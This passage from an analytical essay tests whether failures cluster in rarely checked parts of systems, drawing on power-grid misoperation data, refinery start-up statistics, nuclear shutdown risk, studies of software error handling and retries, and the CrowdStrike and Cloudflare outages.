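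They still don't show that the misoperations mattered. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines NERC's misoperation rate as misoperations divided by all operations of protection systems. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) lists 1,085 misoperations among 19,370 operations in 2024, a rate of 5.6%. If misoperations occurred at random at that rate, an event with 15 operations would have a 58% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.944^15 ≈ 0.58), and an event with three operations would have a 16% chance. The 57% would therefore be striking if a typical event involved three operations, but not if it involved about 15.

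The count is also more likely to include a disturbance if it involves a misoperation, because a misoperation takes an extra line or generator out of service and can make the disturbance large enough to report. That would be a real effect on severity, but it wouldn't mean that misoperations started the disturbances. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* quotes NERC as saying that misoperations have "exacerbated the severity of most cascading power outages", which is a claim about how outages spread.

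Most misoperations have no such consequences. If each of the 34 events in 2024 involved one or two misoperations, only 3% to 6% of that year's total were part of a reported event.

The misoperation rate has fallen from 6.4% in 2020, and WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives 4.3% for the western grid in the last quarter of 2025. Barnes and colleagues cite an older estimate of 10%. But the rate is a share of all operations, and the number of operations is an awkward measure of exposure. In the north-eastern region, the rate rose from 7.4% in 2020 to 12.3% in 2024, partly because there were fewer operations. NERC attributes the drop in operations to causes that are good for the grid, such as better weather and better control of vegetation. About half of the region's misoperations happen without a short circuit, so their number doesn't fall when short circuits become rarer.

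Incorrect settings and relay malfunctions are the most common causes of misoperation in NERC's data. Self-tests cannot find incorrect settings, which fits the leftover reading of the claim. But the "incorrect setting" category includes both errors that lay dormant for ten years and errors that a technician made last week. It doesn't show whether a routine check had reached the relay, or whether a better check would have found the error.

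### Tracing the start-up figures

In process plants such as refineries and chemical works, the usual evidence for the claim is that start-up is dangerous. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, reports in a safety digest that incidents occur five times more often during start-up than during normal operations, and that 50% of refining incidents occur during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

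The CSB cites a 1995 handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-sponsored organisation, for the "five times" figure. The handbook cites a 1992 review by the insurance broker Marsh & McLennan of large property losses, so the figure comes from a collection of unusually expensive accidents that is more than 30 years old.

The CSB doesn't say whether "five times more often" means five times as many incidents or five times as many per hour. It also says that a majority of incidents occur during start-up, although start-up is only a small part of a plant's life. If start-up were five times as dangerous per hour, it would produce most incidents only in plants that spent more than a sixth of their time starting up. In a plant that spent 5% of its time starting up, it would produce about 21% of incidents. If start-up instead produced five incidents for every one in normal operation,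 it would be about 95 times as dangerous per hour in that plant. Five times as many incidents fits the statement about a majority, but the digest is ambiguous.

The CSB cites "a 2010 study" for the 50% figure. The study is *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a Chemical Processing magazine article by two ExxonMobil engineers, Scott Ostrowski and Kelly Keim, on a method for reviewing start-up procedures. They took the figure from an analysis that I. M. Duguid published in a trade bulletin in 1998. Duguid's data covered 500 incidents collected in 1996, according to *Why 10% of Your Operations Cause 50% of Your Safety Incidents*, a blog post by the consultancy LNS Research. The post adds that dozens of conference presentations have repeated the statistic and that no newer data is readily available to confirm it. EPA's *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021) warns plant owners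 that a disproportionate number of accidents occur during start-up and other non-routine operations, but it relies on the CSB and gives no new count. Several authorities therefore appear to agree mainly because they rely on one another.

Ostrowski and Keim define transient operations to include start-up and shutdown, but also runaway reactions, emergency responses and any "loss-of-containment event", meaning an escape of material from the equipment. By that definition, a pipe that bursts during normal production puts the plant into a transient state. If Duguid classified incidents the same way, some of the 50% counted as transient only because an accident had already begun.

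### From shares to rates

Process-safety engineers sometimes make a stronger claim, that about 75% of major accidents occur in non-routine operation, although a plant may spend only 1% to 5% of the year in it. Solving the earlier share formula for the relative rate, with *e* as the fraction of time in non-routine operation and *s* as its share of incidents, gives

[*s*/(1 − *s*)] × [(1 − *e*)/*e*].

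If half of the incidents occur in 5% of the time, the ratio is 1 × 19, or 19. If 75% occur in 1% of the time, it is 3 × 99, or about 300. Ostrowski and Keim say that a typical plant spends less than 10% of its time in transient operations, so their figure of 50% of incidents implies a ratio of at least 9.

The figures of 5, 9, 19 and 300 differ for several reasons. The figure of 5 covers only start-up and may not be a rate per hour, while the others also cover shutdown, maintenance and emergencies. The figures also come from different sets of accidents, and a list of the most expensive losses may not resemble a company's list of reportable leaks. Most importantly, the ratio is very sensitive to the estimated share of time spent in non-routine operation. If 75% of accidents happen during such operation, lowering that estimate from 5% to 1% raises the ratio from 57 to 297.

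There is little evidence behind the time estimates themselves. In Chemical Processing's *What is the best way to manage transient operations*, a speaker asked about statistics on refinery shutdowns said he knew of nobody who logged general information on shutdowns or start-ups. It is also unclear which hours to count. The CSB's digest includes an explosion in a distillation column that had been shut down for five weeks. An analyst who counts this as a shutdown accident should also count those five weeks, and all other time on standby, as exposure. Counting only the hours it takes to shut a plant down would make the accident rate much too high.

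### Incidents during normal operation

More recent counts contradict the claim that most incidents happen outside normal operation. *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents* (Wang, Henriksen and colleagues, 2021) examined 79 incidents from 2010 to 2019 for which investigators or companies had identified contributing factors. About 75% occurred during normal operation. The paper also cites figures of 69% from a study of 81 incidents in 14 industries and 60% from a Dutch government study of 326 incidents.

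Wang and colleagues note that they did not adjust for the time plants spent in each state. Applying the same formula to the remaining incidents gives these ratios:

| Incidents outside normal operation | Basis | Ratio if 10% of time | Ratio if 5% of time | Ratio if 1% of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Stronger claim | 27 | 57 | 297 |
| 50% | Duguid's analysis | 9 | 19 | 99 |
| 40% | Dutch study | 6 | 13 | 66 |
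| 31% | Study of 14 industries | 4 | 9 | 44 |
| 25% | Wang and colleagues | 3 | 6 | 33 |

Even the lowest share implies that non-routine operation is more dangerous per hour than routine operation, as long as plants spend less than a quarter of their time in it. The recent data therefore support the claim about rate but contradict the claim about share.

Differences between the collections might explain some of the disagreement. The US chemical industry includes makers of drugs, soap and paint, many of whom work in batches. A batch plant repeatedly fills, heats and empties its reactors, so an investigator may record a step as normal operation when it would count as a start-up at a refinery. Severity may also matter. Of the 79 incidents, 43 fell in the lowest severity group that Wang and colleagues included, which covers events such as tank overfills without deaths. In the Dutch study, maintenance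 accounted for 20% of incidents but four of the five deaths. Five deaths are too few to generalize from, but they show how a minority of incidents could cause most of the harm.

Insurance records of expensive accidents give an intermediate result. *The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) reports a 2016 analysis of major losses in the oil, gas and petrochemical industries. Failures of operational control caused 57% of the losses, and 63% of those occurred during transient operations, such as start-up and shutdown. Operational control failures during transient operations therefore caused about 36% of all losses. Some of the other losses, such as those caused by corroded equipment, may also have occurred during transient operations, so the total share could be anywhere from 36% to 79%. Clarke, a risk engineer at the insurer Swiss Re, writes that transient operations account for "the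 vast percentage of losses", but these figures don't establish that.

In analyses of causes, too, failures often seem to come from outside the rarely checked cases. When Wang and colleagues weighted contributing factors by severity, design and preventive maintenance came first, followed by safeguards and controls, and then by emergency preparedness, operating procedures and safety culture. These are ordinary parts of running a plant, and companies audit most of them.

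Causes and operating states are different ways of classifying the same accident. A badly designed valve may do no harm for years and then cause an explosion at start-up, and an analyst could count that explosion under design, start-up or both. Primatech's *Causes of Process Safety Incidents* (2016), which summarises an analysis of 68 CSB investigations, reports an average of five issues per incident and as many as 13. It lists abnormal or non-routine work among the top issues, along with safeguards, the siting of hazardous equipment, and procedures. Wang and colleagues appear to describe the same analysis, but they give the number of incidents as 64 and the leading factors as design, safeguards, procedures and preventive maintenance. Their summary does not mention non-routine work, so someone who read only that summary would not learn that it is a major problem.

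A list of leading factors also lacks a denominator, because it leaves out the plants that had the same weaknesses and no accident.

### Reactors at power and shut down

A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after shutdown, because radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel. There is less heat to remove than at full power, but fewer defences may be available during an outage, when crews take some pumps and emergency generators apart for maintenance and may open the containment building. Early nuclear risk studies nevertheless concentrated on reactors at full power.

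Studies of shutdown risk can avoid the confusion in the start-up figures because they estimate both the danger in each state and the time spent in it. Suppose a reactor spends 5% of the year in an outage and is four times as likely to suffer core damage per hour then as at full power. The outage accounts for about 17% of the year's risk (0.20 parts, against 0.95 from operation at power). Readers need both the annual and hourly figures, because the annual total alone would make outages look like a minor concern and the hourly rate alone would make them look like the main one.

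The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps a record that accounts for how long a fault lasted. In its accident sequence precursor programme, analysts estimate how close reported events came to damaging a reactor core. They distinguish initiating events, such as the loss of outside power, from degraded conditions, in which safety equipment could not have worked properly for some period. A degraded condition counts as a precursor if analysts calculate that it added at least one in a million to the probability of core damage over the time it lasted.

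Suppose an emergency generator could not start for six months at a plant that loses outside power once in 50 years. There is a 1% chance that the plant loses power during those six months. If its other defences would then fail once in 1,000 times, the broken generator added 1 in 100,000 to the risk of an accident. If the crew had found the fault after a week, it would have added about one twenty-sixth as much.

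The share of precursors that are degraded conditions would still differ from the share that come from rarely checked cases, because routine checks find some degraded conditions, such as a broken generator revealed by a monthly test. To test the claim, analysts would have to record what revealed each condition, when someone last tested the equipment, and whether that test could have revealed the fault. They would also have to allow for gaps in the risk models that produce precursor scores. A model that omits a way for two defences to fail together will score some latent faults too low.

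### Is start-up neglected or just difficult?

If start-up really is ten times as dangerous per hour as normal running, the reason could be that people analyse it too little, but it could also be that starting a plant is hard. Temperatures and pressures change quickly, and operators do many steps by hand that automatic controls handle the rest of the time. Ostrowski and Keim note that operators and written procedures are often the key protection against an accident in these states.

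Lack of practice is another possible explanation. Clarke points out that better controls and longer intervals between shutdowns mean operators may work for years without experiencing a start-up or an emergency. A crew could therefore carry out even a carefully analysed procedure badly.

If the main problem is that crews are unfamiliar with start-up, the company should pay for simulators and drills. If start-up is inherently dangerous, it should automate the process or start the plant less often. LNS Research recommends more reliable equipment so that plants need fewer start-ups. Crews would then get less practice, but halving the number of start-ups would still reduce start-up accidents unless each remaining start-up became at least twice as dangerous.

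Some direct evidence suggests that start-up receives too little analysis. The standard method in the process industries is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team works through a plant's design and asks what would happen if, say, pressure rose or flow stopped. Clarke writes that at many facilities these studies focus on steady running. Ostrowski and Keim report that conventional studies yield far fewer findings after two or three rounds. ExxonMobil therefore began reviewing procedures for start-up and other transient operations step by step, and 27 of these reviews produced about 1,200 findings, an average of about 44 each.

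These findings show that earlier analyses had missed problems, as the leftover reading predicts. They don't show that the problems were causing accidents, since a finding can be as small as an unclear instruction. More than 90% of ExxonMobil's manufacturing sites had completed an initial review by the time of the article, but Ostrowski and Keim give no incident rates from before and after. In *Understanding and managing the risk during transient operations*, Vaughen (2020) reviewed more than 50 start-up and shutdown incidents and traced them to weak procedures and engineering controls. He argues that proper maintenance or a readiness review could have reduced the risk in many of them. He examined only operations that went wrong, so we can't tell from his results how many successful start-ups had the same weaknesses.

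Start-up is also not always rarely checked. US rules for plants handling very hazardous substances require written start-up procedures and, for new or significantly modified equipment, a safety review before start-up. Conversely, people may do a task often without analysing its hazards. Workers at a Formosa Plastics factory in Illinois cleaned a reactor after every batch, but neither of the plant's hazard analyses had covered cleaning by 2004, when a mistake during that task led to an explosion that killed five people.

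Such exceptions could help distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could compare four groups of operations: frequent and well analysed, frequent and unanalysed, rare and well analysed, and rare and unanalysed. If analysis matters most, the two unanalysed groups should have more incidents per operation; if practice matters most, the two rare groups should. They would need to match operations for inherent difficulty, perhaps by the number of manual steps and the amount of hazardous material, because companies are likely to analyse the operations they already consider dangerous.

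Introducing start-up reviews in stages would provide stronger evidence. A company with many plants could choose at random which to review first, then compare incidents per start-up at the reviewed plants and at those still waiting. If the reviewed plants had fewer incidents, lack of analysis would have been part of the cause, even if start-up is also difficult in itself.

Serious incidents are rare, so it is hard to measure whether a review prevents them. If one start-up in 1,000 leads to a serious incident and a review halves that risk, a company would need nearly 50,000 start-ups with the review and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It could instead count much more common events, such as minor leaks or valves left in the wrong position. But a review also teaches crews to notice and report small problems, so the reviewed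 plants might record more of them even while becoming safer. Automatic logs of pressures, temperatures and valve positions would be less affected, because they record deviations whether or not anyone reports them.

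## Studies of software failures

Accident records from process plants rarely show whether an earlier check could have revealed the cause, but software failures leave better evidence. The faulty code, tests, logs and repair remain available afterward, so researchers can often run the code again and see what would have exposed the fault.

### Errors that programs detect and then mishandle

The best-known evidence comes from *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014), which studied five widely used programs that store or process data across many computers: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. All five are meant to keep working when individual computers fail.

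Yuan and colleagues randomly selected 198 failures, about 40 from each program's public list of reported problems, using only high-priority reports from 2010 or later. Two people examined each failure separately before agreeing on a classification, and the team reproduced 73. They classed 48 of the 198 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data.

When an operation fails in a Java program, the program usually raises an exception, a signal that identifies the kind of error. The program then runs an error handler, which is code written to deal with that error. In 92% of the catastrophic failures (44 of 48), the program had detected an error that need not have been fatal but handled it wrongly. The same was true of only 25% of the other failures.

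One of these failures stopped an entire HDFS cluster. HDFS stores copies of each piece of a file on computers called datanodes, and a central computer, the namenode, keeps track of where the pieces are. Each datanode registers with the namenode when it starts, and should shut down if the two run incompatible versions of the software. The programmers wrote an exception handler to shut it down, but the handler responded to every exception, not just the one for incompatible versions. When a glitch in the namenode caused a different exception during registration, every datanode shut down, although they could have tried again. The programmers fixed the fault by adding a handler that retries after the exception the glitch had caused.

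Yuan and colleagues count this as a trivial mistake, one that a reviewer could spot without knowing how the program works. Such mistakes caused 35% of the catastrophic failures. In most of these cases the handler was empty or only logged a message. In others it shut the system down for too broad a class of errors, as in HDFS, or contained a note such as "TODO" where the code should have been. One unfinished handler in MapReduce disabled a cluster of 4,000 computers.

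In a further 23% of the catastrophic failures, a reviewer would have needed to know the program to see the mistake, but running the error handler once would have exposed it. In HBase, for example, a master computer assigns parts of each table to servers. If a server died at exactly the wrong moment, the master could try twice to record the same part of a table as open. The second attempt raised an exception, and the handler shut down the whole database, as it would have in any test that raised the exception.

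The remaining 34% involved complex mistakes in error handling. In one HDFS failure, a user's computer had faulty memory, so almost everything it read appeared corrupt. It reported each copy of the data as corrupt to the namenode, which accepted the reports and marked the data as lost for everyone, although the copies on disk were sound. The handler worked well for ordinary reports of corruption. To find the fault, a tester would have had to imagine one broken computer sending false reports about thousands of good files.

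The claim in the paper's title is therefore based on the 58% (the 35% plus the 23%), not on the 92%. Even the 58% includes faults in code that tests may have run. A test can run an empty handler many times without anyone noticing the fault, because ignoring an error often has no immediate effect. We can be fairly sure that no test had ever run the code only in the 23%.

### How far the 92% supports the claim

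Part of the contrast between 92% and 25% arises because these systems keep several copies of the data and can replace a failed computer automatically. If one computer's failure stops the whole cluster, something must have gone wrong in the recovery. Incorrect error handling would therefore be common among catastrophic failures of such a system even if its programmers had written and tested their handlers unusually well.

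Based on the published percentages, about 82 of the 198 failures involved wrong error handling, and 44 of those (54%) were catastrophic. Only four of the other 116 or so (3%) were. A reported failure was therefore more than 15 times as likely to be catastrophic if it involved wrong error handling, which is useful for deciding which failures to worry about. If error handlers count as rarely checked, the claim that most failures occur in rarely checked parts is false for the whole sample (about 41%) but true for the catastrophic failures (about 92%).

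HBase made up only a fifth of the sample but contributed 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures. Wrong error handling accounted for 92% of the 48, and excluding HBase would change that figure little. Even if all four exceptions came from the other programs, it would still account for 23 of their 27 catastrophic failures, or 85%. Excluding HBase could have a larger effect on the 58% that simple checks would have caught. If all 21 HBase failures were among those 28, the other programs would have had only seven such failures out of 27. The sample is also small. If the 48 failures are treated as a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 80% to 97% for the 92% figure and 44% to 71% for the 58% figure.

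Yuan and colleagues cite an older study of IBM's MVS operating system that found much lower percentages. Incorrect error recovery caused 21% of the system's failures between 1986 and 1989 and 36% of those with high impact, so it again played a larger part in the worst failures.

Neither study gives a failure rate because, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, errors that a program handles correctly leave no failure report. The reports show that error handlers are a good place to look for the causes of catastrophic failures, but they do not show that a handler is more likely to fail each time it runs than the rest of the program.

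### Searching for the simplest mistakes

Yuan and colleagues wrote a program called Aspirator to find trivial mistakes before they caused failures. It reads compiled Java code without running it and finds the handler for each instruction that could raise an exception. It warns if the handler is empty, only writes to a log, contains "TODO" or "FIXME", or catches a broad class of exceptions and then shuts the program down.

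Some empty handlers are harmless. A programmer may leave a handler empty and check on the next line whether the operation succeeded, so Aspirator looks for such checks and gives no warning when it finds one. Yuan and colleagues also set it to ignore errors from missing files and errors during shutdown.

Aspirator, an automatic checker, examined 36,745 error handlers in nine distributed systems and gave 615 warnings. The researchers classed 121 of these as bugs, 379 as bad practices whose consequences they could not determine, and 115 as false alarms. They reported 171 of the bugs and bad practices to the developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17. Aspirator found new bugs in all nine systems, most of which already used other automatic checkers.

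The 121 bugs amount to about one for every 300 handlers, counting only bugs that fit three simple patterns. There is no equivalent figure for ordinary code, so this rate is not evidence that handlers contain more bugs than the code around them.

Yuan and colleagues point out that Cassandra had both the fewest bugs per handler and the lowest proportion of catastrophic failures. The other programs do not continue the pattern:

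| Program | Catastrophic failures in the sample | Bugs found by Aspirator per 1,000 handlers |
|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 2 of 40 (5%) | 0.5 |
| HBase | 21 of 41 (51%) | 3.2 |
| HDFS | 9 of 41 (22%) | 9.0 |
| MapReduce | 8 of 38 (21%) | 12.2 |

HBase had a much higher proportion of catastrophic failures than HDFS and MapReduce, but fewer bugs per handler. Aspirator examined the newest version of each program, while the failures came from earlier versions, so HBase's programmers may already have fixed many of their worst handlers. The number of trivial mistakes per handler may also be a poor guide to how badly a program can fail.

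The developers' replies help explain why such mistakes survive. One wrote that he saw no reason to handle every exception. In HBase, a programmer had left a handler empty with the comment "Will never happen". The code specified a range of times from *t* to *t* + 1, and an exception would occur only if the end came before the start. But computers store whole numbers in a limited space. If *t* is the largest number that fits, adding one produces a large negative number, so the end comes before the start. HBase would then have ignored the error and might have lost data. Yuan and colleagues also found five empty handlers in Aspirator itself, which they had added just to make the code compile.

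Yuan and colleagues estimate that developers would have prevented 33% of the catastrophic failures in the four Java programs if they had used Aspirator and fixed the bugs it found. This estimate is probably optimistic as a forecast, because the researchers designed the tool's three rules after studying these same failures. The bugs Aspirator found in other systems are better evidence that the rules generalise, though few of those bugs had yet caused a known failure.

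Aspirator cannot find mistakes that depend on what the program is supposed to do, such as the namenode's reliance on a computer with faulty memory. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) makes the same objection to newer pattern-based tools, including some that use a language model to derive their patterns. *Agora* (2026) describes earlier detectors based on language models as good at finding local mistakes but unable to reason about behaviour that spans several components.

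### Rare sequences of ordinary events

The events that trigger these failures are mostly ordinary, such as starting a service, writing a file or adding a computer. Yuan and colleagues counted the smallest number of events needed to reproduce each failure. One event was enough in 23% of cases, two in 50% and three in 17%, and 10% needed four or more. When a failure needed several events, their order mattered 88% of the time.

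This makes failures easy to reproduce but hard to find. Yuan and colleagues could reproduce 98% of the failures on three computers or fewer, and 77% with a unit test, a short program that checks one part of the software. But they already knew which events to use. A tester with a list of 50 possible events could choose and order three different ones in 50 × 49 × 48 = 117,600 ways. One run through all 50 events includes 19,600 of these sequences, so a few dozen long runs would cover most of them. However, other events in a run might repair the damage before the last of the three occurs. Many events also have to involve a particular piece of data, which multiplies the possibilities.

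Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend starting from the error handlers. HDFS had 2,652 of them, so a team could try to write at least one test for each. Hadoop's developers already had a tool that injected errors into the running system, but Yuan and colleagues suggest that the failures in their sample were the ones such tools had missed. An injected error exposes a fault only if the system is already in the right state, and some of those states are rare. For example, 38% of the failures occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time. A team that calls the handler directly can test it without waiting for such a state.

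Fuzzing, or automatic testing with generated inputs, can also leave code untested. Suppose a program reads a file only if its last four bytes match a checksum calculated from the rest. A file of random bytes passes this check about once in 4.3 billion attempts, so a simple fuzzer could run for days and test little more than the code that rejects bad files. Better fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and change it further, but if the program compares all four bytes at once, a partly correct checksum reaches no new code. Engineers can get past the check by removing it during testing or by calculating valid checksums for the generated files. Even then, most fuzzers look for crashes, so they can miss errors that the program silently ignores.

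Starting a service was necessary for 58% of the failures, more than any other kind of event. Like the figures for start-up in refineries, this percentage doesn't account for how often the event occurs. Each start is probably much more likely to contribute to a failure than each write, though, because large clusters start services far less often than they write data. Some services also start only under certain conditions. HBase, for example, starts splitting a table only when the table exceeds a set size, so developers who test with small tables may never run that code.

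### How often tests reach error handling

Researchers can directly measure whether tests make a program encounter errors. For *Exceptional Behaviors* (2026), Hora and Fraser recorded every exception raised while running the test suites of 25 Python systems. The tests ran 5,372 methods (named blocks of code that perform one task), and 21.4% of them raised an exception at least once. The median method in that group raised an exception in one call out of ten, and a quarter of the group did so in at most one call out of a hundred.

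Exceptions are not always rare, however. In 21% of the methods that raised any exceptions, more than half of the calls raised one. Some programmers use exceptions for routine checks, such as whether a file is inside a given folder. One such method in the web framework Flask raised an exception in 441 of its 448 calls. Treating all exception handlers as rarely checked code would therefore misclassify some of the most frequently run handlers.

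These figures also leave out errors that never occurred during testing. A method that raised no exception may be unable to raise one, or its tests may have missed the input that would cause it. *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores* (2026) comes closer to measuring this gap by comparing what a method should do with what its tests check. In popular, well-maintained libraries, the developers' tests left 17.5% of behaviours unchecked, including exceptions, changes to stored data, and the handling of empty inputs. The same tests ran most of the code (high coverage) and detected most of the small faults that researchers had planted in it (high kill scores).

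The gap seems to be much larger for retries. Programs often retry an operation after an error, because many errors are temporary. In *If At First You Don’t Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?* (2024), Stoica, Sethi and colleagues examined all the unit tests of eight popular Java applications. Close to 10% of the tests ran code that could retry an operation, but retries almost never happened, because temporary errors hardly ever occur during testing. Only 0.1% to 0.5% of the tests deliberately created such an error, and most of these checked only whether the program caught it.

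Stoica and colleagues then modified the existing tests to inject errors wherever a program might retry. They also searched the code without running it, using conventional analysis and the language model GPT-4. The modified tests exposed 42 bugs and the search found 87, with 20 bugs in both groups, for a total of 109. The tests alone would have missed 67 of these bugs and the search alone would have missed 22, so a team that relied on either method would have overestimated how thoroughly it had checked.

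### When retrying makes a failure worse

Retries also show why running an error handler once may not be enough to test it. In a sample of 70 reported retry bugs, Stoica and colleagues found that about a third concerned whether to retry, a third when or how many times to retry, and a third how to retry without damaging stored data or leaving old work unfinished. In ten of the bugs, the code did not wait between attempts, and in 13 it had no proper limit on retries. A handler with no delay can still pass a test in which one request fails and the next succeeds.

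The trouble begins when many requests fail together. If each attempt fails with probability *p* and the program retries up to *n* times, the expected number of attempts per request is

1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*^*n*.

If half of all attempts fail and the program allows three retries, it makes an average of 1.875 attempts per request. If three services call one another in a chain and each follows this policy, the last could receive up to 1.875³, or about 6.6, times its normal load.

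Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, derive this limit and compare it with simulations of a chain of five services. The simulated load rose by only 18% to 34%, because overloaded services rejected requests once their queues were full. But when several services failed at once, retries reduced the share of requests that succeeded from 55.4% to 41.5%. Retries took places in the queue that new requests could have used, and many had no chance of succeeding.

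Mehan and Saluja also looked for retry settings in open-source Python projects. Of the 113 settings they found, 35 had no delay before retrying, and only one varied the delay at random, which stops many clients from retrying at the same moment. The settings came from 23 projects, and one project supplied 23 of the settings, so these proportions may not apply to software in general. The simulations also depend on assumptions about capacity and queues that may not hold for real services.

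*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) describes how a brief surge of requests slows a service until clients begin to retry. If the surge lasts long enough, the retries alone can keep the service overloaded after demand returns to normal.

A similar failure occurred at Amazon Web Services in 2011. According to Yuan and colleagues, a configuration change sent heavy traffic to a secondary network that could not carry it, and storage computers began to fail. Others tried to make new copies of the data, found no space, and kept searching without waiting long enough between attempts. The extra traffic from these searches turned a local problem into an outage that affected Reddit, Quora and about 70 other sites.

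In cases like this, the part that is rarely checked is a state of the whole system. The same code may work every day when a single computer fails, and it may pass a test that runs every line. *DDBench* (2026) notes that earlier studies traced the hardest bugs in distributed systems to partial failures, simultaneous actions on different computers, and the rules computers use to coordinate. A team that followed Yuan and colleagues' advice and tested each handler would still need to simulate many failures at once.

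### Outages of large internet services

Yuan and colleagues studied software that anyone can inspect. Companies such as Google and Amazon keep their failure databases private, so *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) draws on news articles and the companies' public reports. It covers 597 outages at 32 services between 2009 and 2015.

One study of service outages examines why services with so much backup equipment still fail. It concludes that a backup helps only if the service detects the first failure, switches over correctly, and has a backup that works, and it describes outages in which each of these steps went wrong. For example, one service monitored surges in reading and writing but not in login requests, and a surge in logins overloaded it. Another moved its users to a second data centre whose caches, which hold copies of frequently used data, were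 empty. Every request therefore went to the main database and overloaded it.

These examples resemble the standby pump that nobody runs, but Gunawi and colleagues did not count how many of the 597 outages involved a failure to detect the fault, switch to the backup or have the backup take over. Their evidence shows that backups fail in several ways at major companies, but not how often these failures cause outages. Successful switches to a backup also rarely make the news.

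Gunawi and colleagues' counts of causes support a different explanation. Among the 242 outages with a known cause, upgrades were the most common cause and contributed to 54 outages (22%), followed by network problems with 52 and software bugs with 51. Another 355 outages had no known cause. The paper gives upgrades as 16% because it counts them as a share of all recorded causes, and some outages had several.

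Upgrades are frequent and planned, and companies normally test them before release. Gunawi and colleagues found that many went wrong because the new software behaved differently in the full system than it had in testing. One company had tested a change that kept data close to its owners, but the change then overloaded a data centre. Companies had checked these upgrades, but not under the conditions in which they failed.

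### Coverage and defects after release

Kochhar, Lo and colleagues studied 100 large open-source projects in *Code Coverage and Postrelease Defects* (2017) and found that test coverage did not predict the number of bugs reported after release. If unchecked code fails more often, programs and files with poor test coverage should have more of these bugs.

One possible reason is that programmers write more tests for code they expect to cause trouble. Suppose that simple files would have two defects each without tests, and difficult files four. If a team tests only the difficult files and removes half of their defects, both kinds end up with two, and coverage appears to make no difference even though the tests helped. Coverage is also a crude measure, because a test can run a line without checking that it did the right thing.

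Results from a single large program can look different. In SAP HANA, a commercial database system, code covered by tests had fewer bugs than expected from an even spread in 70 of the 72 periods examined. In those periods, untested code therefore had more bugs for its size, but not necessarily most of the bugs.

The evidence on code review is mixed. McIntosh and colleagues found in 2014 that the parts of open-source programs where a larger share of changes had been reviewed were less likely to need fixes after release. At Sony Mobile, however, the same measures of review were unrelated to defects. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated McIntosh's analysis, extended it to another project, and did not confirm that the share of changes reviewed predicts defects.

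A module's history may help explain the disagreement. Thongtanunam (2017) found that modules with past or future defects tended to receive less attention from reviewers than modules without such defects. Poor review may have let defects through, but some modules may also be difficult or unpopular, and this may lead to both more defects and fewer willing reviewers. If so, requiring more reviews of those modules might achieve less than the correlation suggests, particularly if the extra reviewers don't understand the code.

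These studies also count every defect equally, whether it misspells a message or loses a database. In Yuan and colleagues' sample, incorrect error handling was involved in a quarter of ordinary failures but nearly all catastrophic ones. A count of all defects could therefore miss a relationship between poor checking and catastrophic failure.

Another rival explanation is that most serious failures come from recent changes, because new code still has all the faults that use would eventually reveal. If so, the failures would come from the code that reviewers examine most, since many software teams review every change before accepting it. Yuan and colleagues did not measure the age of the faulty code in their sample, and they note that some of it may have been new.

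Some failures involve both a recent change and neglected code. HBase relies on a separate library called ZooKeeper to coordinate its computers. Stoica and colleagues describe an upgrade after which ZooKeeper reported a new kind of temporary error. HBase should have retried after this error, but its retry code did not recognise it, and HBase's developers did not correct the code for more than a year. A reviewer who read only the changed lines in ZooKeeper could not have found the fault, because it was in HBase code that nobody had touched.

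## Accident and outage investigations

Investigators can often reconstruct how a single fault got past several checks in turn, because they have access to the wreckage, the records and the people involved. Studies that count failures rarely explain this. In five well-documented failures, something escaped the usual checks in a different way each time. In a sixth, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers had known about the fault for years.

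The most useful question about each case is whether someone could have listed the gap beforehand from information already available. If not, telling organisations to look in neglected places does little good, because nobody would have known which places those were.

### A value that no test had read

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors companies' computers for attacks. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, a CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers around the world. The number online took about ten days to return to roughly 99% of its earlier level.

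According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the crash resulted from a mismatch in the number of data fields. In February 2024 the company had added a template for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 fields, each for one piece of information about an event, but the code that filled them in supplied only 20 values.

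The mismatch did no harm for five months. CrowdStrike's analysts write detection rules by specifying what each field must contain. They can also put a wildcard in a field, which accepts any value, so the software doesn't need to read it. Until July, every rule based on this template had a wildcard in the 21st field. The update on 19 July included a rule that required a particular value there. The software looked for a 21st value in a list of 20, read an invalid part of memory, and crashed Windows.

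The template had passed development tests, pre-release tests and a stress test, and several rules based on it had worked on customers' computers. All of these tests and rules used a wildcard in the 21st field. An automatic validator also examined the new rule, but it assumed that the software would receive 21 values, as the definition specified. As with the pump that had two yearly tests, extra checks added little because they left the same thing untested. Measuring how much code the tests ran might not have helped either. The function that failed also fetched the other 20 values, so the tests had probably run it many times.

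CrowdStrike could have listed this gap with little effort by comparing the number of fields each template defined with the number of values supplied to it. On the day of the outage, its programmers wrote a check that does this, and it found no other template with a mismatch. A list of fields that tests had only filled with a wildcard would have been longer, but it would also have included the 21st field.

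### A switch used in a new way

Cloudflare carries and filters web traffic for other companies. On 5 December 2025, the websites of customers who account for about 28% of that traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes. According to Cloudflare (2025), the outage began when engineers tried to protect customers from a newly discovered weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. They were gradually rolling out a change that let the company's firewall hold more of each request in memory for inspection. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned it off. This seemed safe because no customer traffic depended on the tool.

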